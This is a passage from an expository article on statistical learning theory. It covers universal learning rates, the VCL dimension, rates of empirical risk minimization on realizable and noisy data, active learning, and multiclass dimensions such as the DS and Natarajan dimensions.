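Points off the path now have labels too, and those labels might reveal where the path goes. To prevent this, the proof prunes the tree. For a point x near the top, it colors each node further down by the label its hypothesis gives x. Either some node has only descendants of color 1, or every node has a descendant of color 0. In both cases an infinite tree of a single color remains, with the same number of edges below each node. Repeating this for every point gives a tree in which the labels of earlier nodes contain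 no information about later turns of the path. The binary search tree for thresholds already has this property, because the label of every point outside the remaining gap is already fixed.

We number the nodes level by level. For d ≥ 2, the κ-th node gets probability (d − 1)/d^κ, shared equally by its d points. A sample of n ≈ d^(κ+1)/(8(d − 1)) examples contains d/8 points from this node on average and, with probability at least 3/4, none from later nodes. If the node lies on the hidden path, the learner can do no better than guess the labels of the node's points that are missing from the sample. The error is then at least about d/(64n). For d = 1, the same argument works with probabilities that halve from node to node.

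The bound holds even for a learner that knows the distribution of the points exactly, because that distribution doesn't depend on the learner. So even unlimited unlabeled data cannot improve the order of the linear term for every distribution. Bousquet and colleagues note that unlabeled data probably helps in some practical settings. The theorem does not rule this out, because its hard distribution is artificial.

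The sample sizes at which this proof guarantees a large error are very far apart. With d = 2, the fourth level of the tree starts at about a million examples and the fifth at about 2 × 10²⁵, and the path meets only one node per level. Antos and Lugosi proved a stronger result for the k copies of the interval. If the learner predicts each example from the ones before it, then for some target its expected number of mistakes exceeds (1 − η)(k/2) ln n for infinitely many n. The one-inclusion learner's total is at most about k ln n, so the sample sizes at which its error is large cannot be rare.

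### Half-spaces

Half-spaces in d dimensions have VC dimension d + 1 but VCL dimension d.

Suppose an infinite tree had d + 1 points at every node. Take a point x at the root and follow an edge that labels it 1, so that every half-space further down also labels x as 1. Aberlé and colleagues show that such half-spaces have VC dimension at most d. By Radon's theorem, x and any d + 1 other points split into two groups whose convex hulls overlap. No half-space can label the group with x as 1 and the other group as 0, because both sides of its boundary are convex. Since x always has label 1, one labeling of the other d + 1 points is missing. The node below the root therefore cannot hold d + 1 points, so the tree cannot exist.

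We can build a tree with d points at every node by choosing a half-space and placing the points in general position on its boundary. In the plane, this means placing two points on a line, where label 1 means on or above the line. Moving the line up slightly gives both points label 0, and moving it down gives both label 1. Tilting it about the midpoint between them gives them different labels, in either order. In d dimensions, the boundary can pass just above or just below each of the d points independently.

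Each of these labelings also does not change under any sufficiently small further move, so a whole range of half-spaces remains. We can pick one of them, place d new points on its boundary and repeat the step forever.

In the plane, this amounts to two simultaneous binary searches. A non-vertical line is determined by its heights at x = 0 and x = 1. If both heights lie between 0 and 1, the root can hold the points (0, 1/2) and (1, 1/2). Labels 1 and 0 mean the height at x = 0 is at most 1/2 and the height at x = 1 is above 1/2, so the next node holds (0, 1/4) and (1, 3/4). These two heights are the independent thresholds that Antos and Lugosi's argument requires.

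For half-spaces, the older results give better constants than the general theorem. They show that the error can be nearly d/(2n) for infinitely many n, and that the one-inclusion learner keeps it below (d + 1)/n. The general theorem gives a lower bound of d/(100n) and an upper bound of 8d/n, so its upper bound helps only when the VCL dimension is much smaller than the VC dimension.

### From zero to the VC dimension

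| Class | VC | VCL | Linear term |
|---|---|---|---|
| All labelings of d points | d | 0 | none |
| Thresholds on the whole numbers | 1 | 0 | none |
| Growing cubes | ∞ | 0 | none |
| Thresholds on the real line and m freely labeled points | m + 1 | 1 | order 1/n |
| Thresholds on the real line together with growing cubes | ∞ | 1 | order 1/n |
| Half-spaces in d dimensions | d + 1 | d | order d/n |
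| Unions of at most K intervals | 2K | 2K | order K/n |
| Groups of 1, 2, 3, … lines, one group per hypothesis | ∞ | ∞ | order 1/n, constant unbounded |
| All functions on the whole numbers | ∞ | ∞ | arbitrarily slow |

If we cut off an infinite tree with k points per node after n levels, we get an epoch tree with kn points on every path. The VCL dimension is therefore at most ED_n/n for every n. For half-spaces, ED_n = dn + 1, so letting n grow again gives d. The VCL dimension can be smaller than this bound. For example, thresholds on the whole numbers have ED_n = n, which gives a bound of 1, but their VCL dimension is 0.

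The achievable rate can also depend on which targets count as realizable. Antos and Lugosi require the target to be in H. Under that definition, the class of all finite sets of real numbers allows exponential rates despite its infinite VC dimension, because the learner for growing cubes works here too. Bousquet and colleagues also allow targets that hypotheses in H can approximate arbitrarily well. An infinite set of whole numbers is then a possible target, since finite sets can cover all but an arbitrarily small part of its probability. The same class has an infinite VCL tree, so it requires arbitrarily slow rates under this definition.

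### What the distribution still decides

The VCL dimension puts no limit on C or on 1/c, so it doesn't bound the kick-in time. A sample that exceeds both the kick-in time and order d · log(1/δ)/ε is enough for a PAC guarantee.

When d = 0, the entire learning curve depends on the distribution. For growing cubes, suppose the points are uniform on a block of a million points labeled by coin tosses. After 100,000 examples the learner has not seen about 90% of the points, so its error is about 45%, although it will eventually fall exponentially. For any number of examples, a large enough block keeps the error near one half.

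Bousquet and colleagues leave open how C and c depend on H and the distribution, and how much the gap of 800 between the constants can shrink.

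## Do standard algorithms and noisy data follow the same rates?

The best learners for a fixed distribution take a vote over many batches, whereas most practical methods look for a single hypothesis that fits the data well. The standard model of these practical methods is empirical risk minimization (ERM). On realizable data, ERM has four possible rates, compared with three for the best learners, and is often slower. Noise slows both kinds of learner, and on some classes ERM is still slower than the best learner.

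### One sequence instead of a tree

Usually many hypotheses in H fit a realizable sample, and *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization* measures the error of the worst one that ERM could choose. An infinite Littlestone tree slows every learner because the true labels could follow any of its branches, but a single branch is enough for ERM to choose a bad hypothesis.

An infinite eluder sequence is a list of labeled points such that, for every k, some hypothesis in H agrees with the first k − 1 labels and disagrees with the k-th. For example, the list 1, 2, 3, … with every label 0 is an infinite eluder sequence for thresholds on the whole numbers, because the threshold with cut-off k labels 1 to k − 1 as 0 and k as 1.

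Every infinite class has such a sequence. Any infinite set of hypotheses contains two that disagree on some point, and at least one of that point's two labels is shared by infinitely many hypotheses in the set. We give the point that label and repeat the step with the hypotheses that share it. At each step, the hypotheses with the other label match all the earlier labels but not the new one.

Suppose number i has probability 2^(−i) and every label is 0. No threshold labels everything 0, but thresholds with large cut-offs have error arbitrarily close to 0, so the data count as realizable. ERM must output a threshold, and the worst one that fits the sample has its cut-off just after the largest number seen. Its expected error is the probability that a new number exceeds all n earlier ones, which is about 0.72/n. A learner that predicts 0 until it sees a label 1 makes no errors on this data.

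ERM is this slow only because the target lies outside the class. If the target is a threshold with a finite cut-off, ERM has zero error once the sample contains the nearest possible point on each side of the cut-off, so its expected error falls exponentially with sample size.

The same argument gives a lower bound of order 1/n for any class with an infinite eluder sequence. On a finite class, ERM's error always falls exponentially. ERM therefore has an exponential rate exactly when H is finite, whereas the best learner achieves one under the weaker condition that H has no infinite Littlestone tree.

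### Star sets and an extra logarithm

A set of points is a star set centered at a labeling if, for each point in the set, some hypothesis in H disagrees with the labeling at that point and nowhere else in the set. The star number s is the size of the largest star set, or infinity if star sets can be arbitrarily large. It is at least the VC dimension, because every shattered set is a star set.

For thresholds on the real line, s is 2, because moving the cut-off can change the label of exactly one point in a finite set only if that point is the nearest on its side. If each hypothesis instead gives label 1 to exactly one whole number, s is infinite, because every finite set is a star set centered at the all-0 labeling.

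If s is finite, ERM has expected error at most s/(n + 1). Given n + 1 random points, a point is critical if some hypothesis fits all the others but errs on it. The critical points form a star set centered at the target's labels, so there are at most s of them. After training on the first n points, ERM can err on the last one only if that point is critical, and each point is equally likely to come last.

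An infinite star-eluder sequence consists of blocks of 1, 2, 3, … labeled points. Each block is a star set centered at its own labels, meaning that for each point in the block, some hypothesis that agrees with all earlier blocks disagrees with the block's labels at that point only. For example, take the class of hypotheses that each assign label 1 to a single whole number and 0 to all others. The blocks {1}, {2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and so on, with every label 0, form such a sequence.

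Suppose a block has a total probability of 10%, spread evenly over 1,000 points, and all later blocks together have a probability of one in a million. A sample of 69,000 examples misses at least one of the 1,000 points with a probability of about 63%. If it also contains no point from later blocks, ERM can output a hypothesis that errs on the missing point. The error is then 0.0001, or about 7/n, where n is the sample size and 7 is roughly the natural logarithm of the number of points in the block.

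We choose the blocks one after another so that a single distribution is hard at infinitely many sample sizes. Each new block gets so little probability that samples of the earlier critical sizes rarely contain a point from it, and so many points that the logarithm of their number is comparable to log n. The small probabilities correct an error in the published proof, which gives the later blocks too much probability. ERM then cannot learn faster than (log n)/n, a rate that is never optimal among all learners, and if the VC dimension is finite, the PAC bound gives a matching upper bound for ERM.

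An infinite star number does not guarantee an infinite star-eluder sequence. Suppose the domain is split into finite blocks of growing size, and each hypothesis assigns label 1 to one point in some block and to every point in earlier blocks, and 0 to all other points. Each block is a star set, so the star number is infinite. But only finitely many hypotheses assign label 0 to any given point, and star sets centered at the all-1 labeling have at most two points. ERM therefore has rate 1/n on this class, although its worst-case error over all distributions is of order (log n)/n. Nobody has found a simple dimension that separates the two rates.

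On every infinite class with finite Littlestone dimension, ERM has rate exactly (log n)/n, while the best learner's error falls exponentially. Any infinite class has an infinite eluder sequence, and for each k, some hypothesis h_k first disagrees with that sequence at the k-th point. By Ramsey's theorem, there is an infinite subsequence on which these hypotheses either all agree with the sequence at every later point or all disagree. If they disagree, the subsequence contains threshold patterns of every length, so the Littlestone dimension is infinite. When the dimension is finite, they must therefore agree, which makes the subsequence an infinite star set and prevents ERM from having a rate faster than (log n)/n.

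### When the VC dimension is infinite

An infinite VC-eluder sequence also has blocks of 1, 2, 3, … points, but the hypotheses that agree with the labels on all earlier blocks must shatter the next block. The growing cubes, in which each hypothesis labels one block arbitrarily and every other point 0, have such a sequence with every label 0.

A class H has an infinite VC-eluder sequence exactly when its VC dimension is infinite. Any finite set of points splits H into finitely many parts, each made up of the hypotheses that label those points the same way. If H has infinite VC dimension, so does at least one part, because a finite union of classes of finite VC dimension has finite VC dimension. We can therefore pick a shattered block, label it so that the hypotheses consistent with the labels still have infinite VC dimension, and repeat with a larger block that those hypotheses shatter.

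On these classes ERM can be arbitrarily slow. Suppose a block of the growing cubes contains a million equally likely points with a total probability of 10%, and every label is 0. After a million examples, about 100,000 have come from the block, so at least 90% of its points are missing from the sample. ERM can output the hypothesis that labels all the missing points 1, for an error of about 9%. A learner that predicts 1 only on points it has seen with label 1 makes no error.

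ERM may even fail to converge. Let H contain the hypothesis that labels every point 1 and, for each finite set of real numbers, the hypothesis that labels the points in that set 1 and all other points 0. If the points are uniform on the interval from 0 to 1 and every label is 1, ERM may output the hypothesis that labels only the sample points 1, which has error 1 for every sample size.

ERM's rates also depend on constants like the VCL dimension. One is the VC-eluder dimension, the largest d for which H has an infinite sequence of shattered blocks with d points each. If it is finite, ERM's error is at least of order d/n for infinitely many n, and at most of order (d log n)/n plus a distribution-dependent term that falls exponentially. The VC-eluder dimension lies between the VCL and VC dimensions. Suppose H consists of every hypothesis that labels m extra points arbitrarily and gives label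 1 to exactly one whole number. Its VC dimension is m + 1, but its VC-eluder dimension is 1.

These results apply to ERM that makes the worst choice among the hypotheses that fit the data. Suppose we add the all-0 hypothesis to the class of hypotheses that each label a single whole number 1. A learner that outputs the all-0 hypothesis until a label 1 appears is a form of ERM, and its error falls exponentially. The best rate that ERM can achieve in general with a good choice is an open question.

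### ERM on noisy data

When no hypothesis fits the data, we measure a learner by its excess error, which is its error minus the lowest error in H. If the VC dimension is finite, the worst-case excess error is of order n^(−1/2), but under a fixed distribution it can be slightly smaller. A learner has rate o(n^(−1/2)) if, for every distribution, its excess error times √n goes to zero, at a speed that may depend on the distribution.

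Hanneke and Xu (2025), in *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning*, proved that ERM has three possible rates for classes of at least three hypotheses:

- If H is finite, the rate is e^(−n).
- If H is infinite and has finite VC dimension, the rate is o(n^(−1/2)), and no fixed rate faster than n^(−1/2) holds for every distribution.
- If the VC dimension is infinite, ERM is arbitrarily slow or worse.

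If H is finite, there is a gap g between the lowest error in H and the next lowest. ERM can choose a worse hypothesis only if some hypothesis's observed error differs from its true error by at least g/2. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of this by 2|H|e^(−g²n/2).

A rough calculation shows where the rate for infinite classes comes from. Suppose a point has probability p and its label is 1 with probability 1/2 + b or 1/2 − b. The learner needs about 1/b² examples at this point to tell which label is more common, and so about 1/(pb²) examples in total. Until then it may choose the wrong label, which adds 2pb to its error. If n examples are not enough, b is at most about 1/√(pn), so this point adds at most about 2√(p/n) to the excess error.

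In the worst-case theory, b can shrink as n grows while p stays the same, which gives the full n^(−1/2) rate. Under a fixed distribution, the learner eventually settles the label of every point of noticeable probability, so only points with ever smaller p remain in doubt and the factor √p goes to zero. With a million examples, a point of probability 1% can add about 0.0002, and one of probability 0.01% only 0.00002.

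An infinite eluder sequence is enough to make ERM this slow. If the sample contains more wrong labels than right ones at the k-th point and no later points, a hypothesis that disagrees with the sequence at the k-th point fits the sample better than those that agree with it past that point. Classes that ERM learns at rates 1/n and (log n)/n on realizable data therefore fall into one category on noisy data.

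Hanneke and Xu show that ERM's excess error is at most of order √(q/n), where q is the probability that ERM's output disagrees with a best function. As n grows, q goes to zero.

### The rate depends on the Bayes-optimal classifier

Some distributions are easier for ERM than the general theorem suggests. The Bayes-optimal classifier gives each point its more likely label, and no function has a lower error. For a given Bayes-optimal classifier f, ERM's rate depends only on sequences in H whose labels come from f:

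- If there is no infinite eluder sequence with these labels, the rate is e^(−n).
- If there is an infinite eluder sequence but no infinite VC-eluder sequence, the rate is o(n^(−1/2)).
- If there is an infinite VC-eluder sequence, ERM is arbitrarily slow or worse.

For example, let H consist of the all-1 hypothesis and, for each whole number, the hypothesis that labels only that number 1. If label 1 is more likely everywhere, ERM's excess error falls exponentially, because seeing label 1 at two different points rules out every hypothesis except all-1. If label 0 is more likely everywhere, the rate is o(n^(−1/2)), because infinitely many hypotheses remain after any finite number of 0 labels.

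Sorting distributions by the best function that H can approximate doesn't always work, because two very different functions can have the same lowest error. If only one of them is the center of an infinite eluder sequence, ERM can be slow because of that function, even though the other looks easy to learn.

### The best learner on noisy data

In January 2026, Hanneke and Moran determined the optimal rates for every class with at least two hypotheses:

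- If H is finite, the optimal rate is e^(−n).
- If H is infinite but has no infinite Littlestone tree, the optimal rate is e^(−o(n)).
- If H has an infinite Littlestone tree but no infinite VCL tree, the optimal rate is o(n^(−1/2)).
- If H has an infinite VCL tree, learning can be arbitrarily slow.

The rate e^(−o(n)) means that for every function ψ(n) that grows more slowly than n, such as n/ln n, some learner achieves the rate e^(−ψ(n)). No learner achieves an excess error of at most Ce^(−cn) for every distribution, even if C and c > 0 are allowed to depend on the distribution.

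Infinite classes do not achieve the exponential rate because a noisy sample can look as if it came from another distribution. Suppose the i-th point of an infinite eluder sequence has probability 2^(−i) and each label is wrong 10% of the time. For a fixed k, a second distribution is the same except that, from the k-th point on, the labels follow without noise the hypothesis that first disagrees with the sequence at that point. Given enough data from the second distribution, a successful learner must predict that hypothesis's label at the k-th point.

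If N examples fall at the i-th point or beyond, their noisy labels all match this hypothesis with probability at least 0.1^N. When they do, the learner chooses the wrong label at the i-th point. Since N is rarely more than 4 · 2^(−i)n, the learner's error is at least about a constant times e^(−cn), where c = 4 · 2^(−i) · ln 10. This c is about 0.009 for i = 10 and 0.000009 for i = 20. It approaches 0 as i grows, so no positive c works for all large n.

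### Why an infinite Littlestone tree rules out a fixed faster rate

Given any fixed rate R(n) that falls faster than n^(−1/2), Hanneke and Moran use a random path through an infinite Littlestone tree to construct a distribution for which that rate fails. Each point's more likely label is the direction the path takes there, so no learner can know it in advance.

Let the k-th point on the path have probability p. Since √n · R(n) goes to zero, we can choose a sample size n with √n · R(n) < √p/4. Let the labels at this point have bias b = R(n)/(2p), so that choosing the wrong label increases the error by exactly R(n). Detecting the direction of the bias takes on the order of p²/R(n)² examples of this point. The sample contains only about pn, which is much too few because n · R(n)² < p/16.

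Deeper points on the path would also reveal the direction, so the next point gets a probability below 1/(4n), and the sample probably contains no deeper points. The learner then chooses the wrong label with probability above 1/30. Repeating the choice of n and p at every level, and averaging over paths as in the realizable proof, gives one distribution on which the learner's excess error is at least R(n)/30 for infinitely many n.

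This doesn't contradict the o(n^(−1/2)) upper bound because the biases depend on R. Once they are fixed, the excess error still falls faster than n^(−1/2), but more slowly than R. The critical sample sizes can also be very far apart. With R(n) = n^(−0.6), the construction starts at about 34 million examples, and the next critical size is about 5 × 10⁴⁶.

### How the learner copes with wrong labels

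For classes without an infinite Littlestone tree, the learner again trains on batches and takes a vote, but the labels in a batch may now be wrong. It therefore trains the realizable learner on each of the 2^b possible labelings of a batch of b points, one of which matches the best function. It then uses held-out examples to select the best predictor from each batch.

To keep this selection's failure probability at or below e^(−ψ(n)), we have to allow an uncertainty of about √(ψ(n)/n) in the error estimates. This uncertainty has to fall below the gap between the best predictor and the next best. Because the gap is unknown, ψ(n) must grow more slowly than n.

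The argument assumes that no function outside H has lower error than every function H can approximate. If one does, the learner switches to a general method that converges to the lowest possible error for every distribution. The learner's error eventually falls below the best in H, so its excess error becomes negative.

For classes with an infinite Littlestone tree but no infinite VCL tree, each relabeled batch gives a list of forbidden patterns, and the learner runs ERM over the labelings that avoid them. Hanneke and Moran had to prove a new bound for this step because not even an n^(−1/2) rate was known for such lists.

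The table compares the best learner with ERM on several classes. Every VC-eluder sequence is a star-eluder sequence, and every star-eluder sequence is an eluder sequence, so the second column lists only the strongest type each class has.

| Class | Infinite structures | Best learner, realizable | ERM, realizable | Best learner, agnostic | ERM, agnostic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite, at least three hypotheses | none | e^(−n) | e^(−n) | e^(−n) | e^(−n) |
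| Thresholds on the whole numbers | eluder sequence | e^(−n) | 1/n | e^(−o(n)) | o(n^(−1/2)) |
| Single whole numbers | star-eluder sequence | e^(−n) | (log n)/n | e^(−o(n)) | o(n^(−1/2)) |
| Growing cubes | VC-eluder sequence | e^(−n) | arbitrarily slow | e^(−o(n)) | arbitrarily slow |
| Thresholds on the real line | Littlestone tree, eluder sequence | 1/n | 1/n | o(n^(−1/2)) | o(n^(−1/2)) |
| Half-planes | Littlestone tree, star-eluder sequence | 1/n | (log n)/n | o(n^(−1/2)) | o(n^(−1/2)) |
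| Thresholds on the real line together with growing cubes | Littlestone tree, VC-eluder sequence | 1/n | arbitrarily slow | o(n^(−1/2)) | arbitrarily slow |
| All functions on the whole numbers | VCL tree | arbitrarily slow | arbitrarily slow | arbitrarily slow | arbitrarily slow |

ERM's worst-case optimality on agnostic data does not carry over to a fixed distribution, as the rows for whole numbers show.

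### Choosing which labels to buy

In active learning, the learner sees many unlabeled points and chooses which labels to request. A simple method, CAL (named after Cohn, Atlas and Ladner), goes through the points one by one and requests a label only if the hypotheses that fit the labels seen so far disagree on that point.

On realizable data, the star number s limits the number of labels the learner needs. The t-th point needs a label only if it is critical among the first t points, which happens with probability at most s/t. Over m points, the learner requests at most about s(1 + ln m) labels on average, and its expected error is at most s/(m + 1), so the error falls exponentially in the number of labels. For thresholds on the real line, this gives an expected error of at most two in a million with fewer than 30 labels on average.

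Hanneke and Yang showed in 2015 that the star number determines whether choosing which points to label can sharply reduce the number of labels needed in the worst case. If the star number is infinite, some distributions force every learner to request on the order of 1/ε labels to reach error ε. For example, if each classifier assigns label 1 to exactly one whole number, the learner may have to check about 1/ε equally likely numbers to find the one with label 1.

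The same class is easy to learn under a fixed distribution. The learner can request labels from the most to the least frequent point in the unlabeled data. If the positive point has probability p, finding it takes about 1/p labels. The error is then zero unless the unlabeled sample was unrepresentative, and enough unlabeled data make that arbitrarily unlikely.

Hanneke, Karbasi, Moran and Velegkas worked out the general theory for realizable data in 2024, for learners that fix the number of unlabeled examples in advance. If H has no infinite Littlestone tree, the error can fall arbitrarily fast in the number of labels n. If H has an infinite Littlestone tree but no infinite VCL tree, the optimal rate is o(1/n) when H has an infinite tree built from star sets and e^(−n) when it doesn't. If H has an infinite VCL tree, the error may still fall arbitrarily slowly. The agnostic theories of 2025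 and 2026 cover only learners that receive a label with every example.

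## What replaces these dimensions when labels are not just 0 and 1?

With more than two labels, the Daniely–Shalev-Shwartz (DS) dimension determines how many random examples a learner needs, and a version of the Littlestone dimension gives the exact number of mistakes an adversary can force. For real-valued labels, the corresponding dimensions depend on a scale. They determine whether a class can be learned from noisy data, but they can be infinite even when a learner can identify any function in the class from one noiseless example.

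### Three ways to shatter two points

With more than two labels, requiring H to produce every possible labeling of a shattered set would be too strict, because a class that uses only two labels at each point can already be as hard to learn as a binary class. Theorists use three weaker conditions. Each defines a dimension, the size of the largest set of points that meets the condition:

- For the Natarajan dimension (Nat), every point has two labels of its own, and H produces all 2^d combinations of them.
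- For the graph dimension, there is a reference labeling such that, for every subset of the points, some hypothesis in H agrees with the reference on that subset and disagrees with it at every other point. The disagreeing labels can be anything.
- For the DS dimension (DS), the labelings that H produces include a pseudo-cube. This is a finite, nonempty set of labelings in which each one has a neighbor at every point, meaning another labeling in the set that differs from it there and nowhere else.

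| Condition on two points | Labelings that meet it |
|---|---|
| Natarajan | (1,2), (1,4), (3,2), (3,4) |
| DS, but not Natarajan | (1,2), (3,2), (3,4), (5,4), (5,6), (1,6) |
| Graph, but not DS | (0,0), (0,1), (2,0), (3,4) |

*A Characterization of Multiclass Learnability* (Brukhim, Carmon and colleagues, 2022) draws the six labelings in the middle row as the sides of a hexagon whose corners are the labels. Two sides meet at every corner, so each labeling has one neighbor that differs only in the first label and one that differs only in the second. The Natarajan condition requires a cycle of four sides, which the hexagon does not contain. In the last row, the reference labeling is (0,0), and (3,4) has no neighbor.

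If a set of points meets the Natarajan condition, its labelings include a pseudo-cube. Any set whose labelings include a pseudo-cube also meets the graph condition, with any labeling in the pseudo-cube as the reference. To find a labeling that disagrees with the reference on exactly a given subset, we start at the reference and, for each point in the subset, move to a neighbor that differs only at that point. So Natarajan dimension ≤ DS dimension ≤ graph dimension, and with two labels all three equal the VC dimension.

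### Learnable classes with infinite graph dimension

Natarajan and Tadepalli introduced the Natarajan dimension (Nat) and the graph dimension in the late 1980s. *Multiclass Learnability and the ERM principle* (Daniely, Sabato and colleagues, 2013) gives bounds on the number of examples needed in terms of each. Every learner needs at least order (Nat + log(1/δ))/ε examples on realizable data. The graph dimension determines, up to a factor of log(1/ε), how many examples the worst form of ERM needs. With k labels, the graph dimension is at most 4.67 · log₂ k times Nat, so if k is finite, either dimension determines whether a class is learnable. For 50,000 labels this upper limit is about 73 times Nat, and with infinitely many labels there is no limit.

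The Cantor class is learnable even though its graph dimension is infinite. For each finite set A of whole numbers, a hypothesis labels the members of A with the name "A" and every other number with a star. The graph dimension is infinite because, for any finite set, some hypothesis differs from the all-star labeling on exactly that set. But a single label other than a star identifies the target, so a learner that predicts only stars until it sees another label needs at most ln(1/δ)/ε examples, or 60 for ε = δ = 0.05. This learner is a form of ERM. Another form of ERM outputs the hypothesis whose set A contains every unseen number up to some large bound. If the data are uniform on 1,000 numbers below that bound and every label is a star, its error after 100 examples is still about 90%.

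With labels 0 and 1, a proper learner can learn any class with finite VC dimension. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz (2014), in *Optimal Learners for Multiclass Problems*, showed that this fails with many labels. Suppose there are 1,000 points, and each hypothesis picks a set A of exactly 500 of them, labels those points "A" and labels the rest with a star. If the true A is random and the data are uniform on the points outside it, the learner sees only stars. A proper learner must still choose some set of 500 points, and after seeing 50 different points its best choice has an expected error of about 47%. Predicting stars everywhere has no error, but that hypothesis is outside the class. Combining such classes of every size gives a learnable class that no proper learner can learn.

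### An unlearnable class with Natarajan dimension 1

An infinite DS dimension rules out learning. Suppose H produces a pseudo-cube on d points, and we draw the target's labels uniformly from it. If a point is missing from the sample, it has at least two equally likely labels even when the learner knows the labels of all the other points, so the learner errs there with probability at least 1/2. If we use the pseudo-cube in place of the coin tosses in the PAC lower bound, we find that every learner needs at least order DS/ε examples.

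The argument needs the pseudo-cube to be finite, because a countably infinite set has no uniform distribution. Brukhim and colleagues describe an infinite class that starts with the all-0 function and repeatedly adds, for every function and every point, a copy changed only at that point, where it gets a new label. Every function in this class has a neighbor at every point, but the DS dimension is 1 and the class is learnable.

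Natarajan asked in 1989 whether a finite Nat is enough for learning with infinitely many labels. The question stayed open until Brukhim and colleagues showed that it is not, by building a class with Nat 1 and infinite DS. Their construction needs pseudo-cubes on any number of points in which no two points meet the Natarajan condition. The hexagon is the example for two points. The smallest they know of have 54 labelings for three points and 118,098 for four.

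Translating the problem into topology gives pseudo-cubes of every size. Each label becomes a corner, colored by the point it belongs to, and each labeling of three points becomes a triangle with one corner of each color. For more points, simplices replace triangles. In a pseudo-cube, any corner of a simplex can be swapped for another of the same color. Two points meet the Natarajan condition exactly when some cycle of four corners alternates between their colors. In 2003, Tadeusz Januszkiewicz and Jacek Świątkowski constructed finite complexes of every dimension without such cycles. The unlearnable class places one of the resulting pseudo-cubes of each size on its own set of points. Each hypothesis follows a labeling from one pseudo-cube and gives a special label to all points outside that pseudo-cube's set.

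### Why a finite DS dimension is enough

Suppose the DS dimension d is finite. The labelings that H gives to any d + 1 points then contain no pseudo-cube, so every finite set of these labelings includes one that has no neighbor at some point. Removing such labelings one at a time gives a prediction rule for the one-inclusion graph. If we hold out each of the d + 1 points in turn, this rule predicts at least one of them correctly. So after d random examples, the learner is right on a new point with probability at least 1/(d + 1).

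For d = 9, the learner's guaranteed chance of predicting the right label is only 10%, too low for standard boosting, which needs an error below one half. Brukhim and colleagues instead collect several predictions into a menu. They take d + t examples, run the learner on every subset of d examples, and list all the answers. The menu contains the true label with probability at least (t + 1)/(d + t + 1). With d = 9 and t = 3, it has at most 220 entries and the guarantee rises to about 31%. Repeating the step on the examples whose true labels were missing from earlier menus gives a combined menu that contains the true label for every example in the sample.

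Each point now has a menu of p possible labels, and on the order of Nat · log p examples are enough to train a moderately accurate predictor. Restricting H to hypotheses that always choose from the menu could leave none, because a hypothesis that matches the sample may choose labels outside the menu at other points. The one-inclusion learner avoids this problem because it needs only the labelings of the sample and the new point. A vote over several such predictors labels the whole sample correctly.

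The result is a sample compression scheme, which implies learnability. Up to logarithms, the menus take about d²/t examples and the vote about d · t, so setting t = √d balances the two at d^1.5. This gave a bound of order DS^1.5/ε on the number of examples, up to logarithms, which is √DS times the lower bound.

### Closing the square-root gap

The √DS comes from using menus, and a sharper analysis of the one-inclusion graph removes it. With many labels, an edge of this graph joins all labelings that agree everywhere except possibly at one point. The learner picks one labeling per edge, so on an edge with m labelings it is wrong for m − 1 of them. The density of a finite set W of labelings is the sum of m − 1 over all edges, divided by |W|. This is the number of held-out points on which the learner errs, averaged over the labelings in W. Some prediction rule errs on at most d held-out points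 for every labeling in W, where d is the largest density of any subset of W, rounded up.

Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz conjectured that the density is at most a constant times the DS dimension. Pabbaraju (2026) proved in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Multiclass and List Learning* that it is at most the DS dimension itself.

To see why, we replace labels with numbers, so each labeling in W becomes a list w₁, …, w_n. The real-valued functions on W form a vector space of dimension |W|. Some of these functions are products of powers of the coordinates, such as w₁²w₃. By a lemma from *An Optimal Sauer Lemma Over k-ary Alphabets* (2026), the products involving at most DS different coordinates span the space, so some |W| of them form a basis.

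Let N_i be the number of edges at point i. A basis product without w_i is constant on each of these edges. The functions constant on these edges form a space of dimension N_i, so at most N_i basis products leave out w_i, and at least |W| − N_i contain it. Summing |W| − N_i over all points gives the sum of m − 1 over all edges, which is |W| times the density. Each of the |W| basis products contains at most DS coordinates, so this sum is at most DS · |W| and the density is at most DS.

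The lemma follows from the definition of a pseudo-cube. If n is larger than DS, W is not a pseudo-cube, so some labeling in it has no neighbor at some point. Its labels at the other points then distinguish it from the rest of W. By induction on n, some combination of the allowed products equals 1 at this labeling and 0 at all others. Removing the labeling and repeating the step gives |W| independent functions. Counting the allowed products gives a sharp version of the Sauer–Shelah lemma. For example, with three labels and DS = 2, a class produces at most 201 of the 59,049 possible labelings of ten points.

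Pabbaraju's learner trains one-inclusion predictors on longer and longer initial parts of the sample and takes a vote. It needs at most

9.64 · (DS + log(2/δ))/ε

examples, which matches the lower bound up to a constant. For DS = 100 this removes a factor of 10 as well as the logarithms. With two labels DS equals VC, so the formula also covers rectangles. At ε = δ = 0.05 it gives fewer than 1,800 examples, compared with 3,854 from the classical bound.

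With two labels, the size of the best compression schemes depends only on the VC dimension, but with many labels it can also grow with the number of examples. Pabbaraju shows that a scheme for m examples may have to keep on the order of DS · log m of them, and that this is always enough.

### Noisy labels and lists

On agnostic data, two dimensions matter at once. Combining Pabbaraju's theorem with a result by Cohen, Erez and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity of Agnostic Multiclass Classification*, gives, up to logarithms,

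DS/ε + (Nat + log(1/δ))/ε².

For a class with Nat = 1 and DS = 1,000, the DS term is larger until ε falls to about 0.001. Below that, the number of examples grows as if the class had dimension 1.

The learner of Cohen and colleagues first finds a short menu of labels for each point. The menu must contain the best hypothesis's label nearly every time that hypothesis is right. It is not enough for the menu to often contain the true label. Suppose H consists of the constant hypotheses 0 to K, and the label is 0 one third of the time and otherwise uniform on 1 to K. The menu {1, …, K} contains the true label two thirds of the time, but for large K a predictor that follows it is almost always wrong, whereas always predicting 0 is right one third of the time. Finding a menu that meets this requirement takes about DS/ε examples. The remaining problem has few labels per point, so Nat controls it.

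A learner may also be allowed to answer with a list of ℓ labels and succeed if the true label is among them. Charikar and Pabbaraju (2022) proved in *A Characterization of List Learnability* that a class is learnable in this setting exactly when its ℓ-DS dimension is finite. This dimension is defined like the DS dimension, but each labeling must have at least ℓ neighbors at every point instead of at least one. The hexagon class has DS dimension 2, but its 2-DS dimension is 1 because no labeling has two neighbors at the same point. The optimal number of examples on realizable data is again of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε, where d is the ℓ-DS dimension.

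### Mistakes against an adversary

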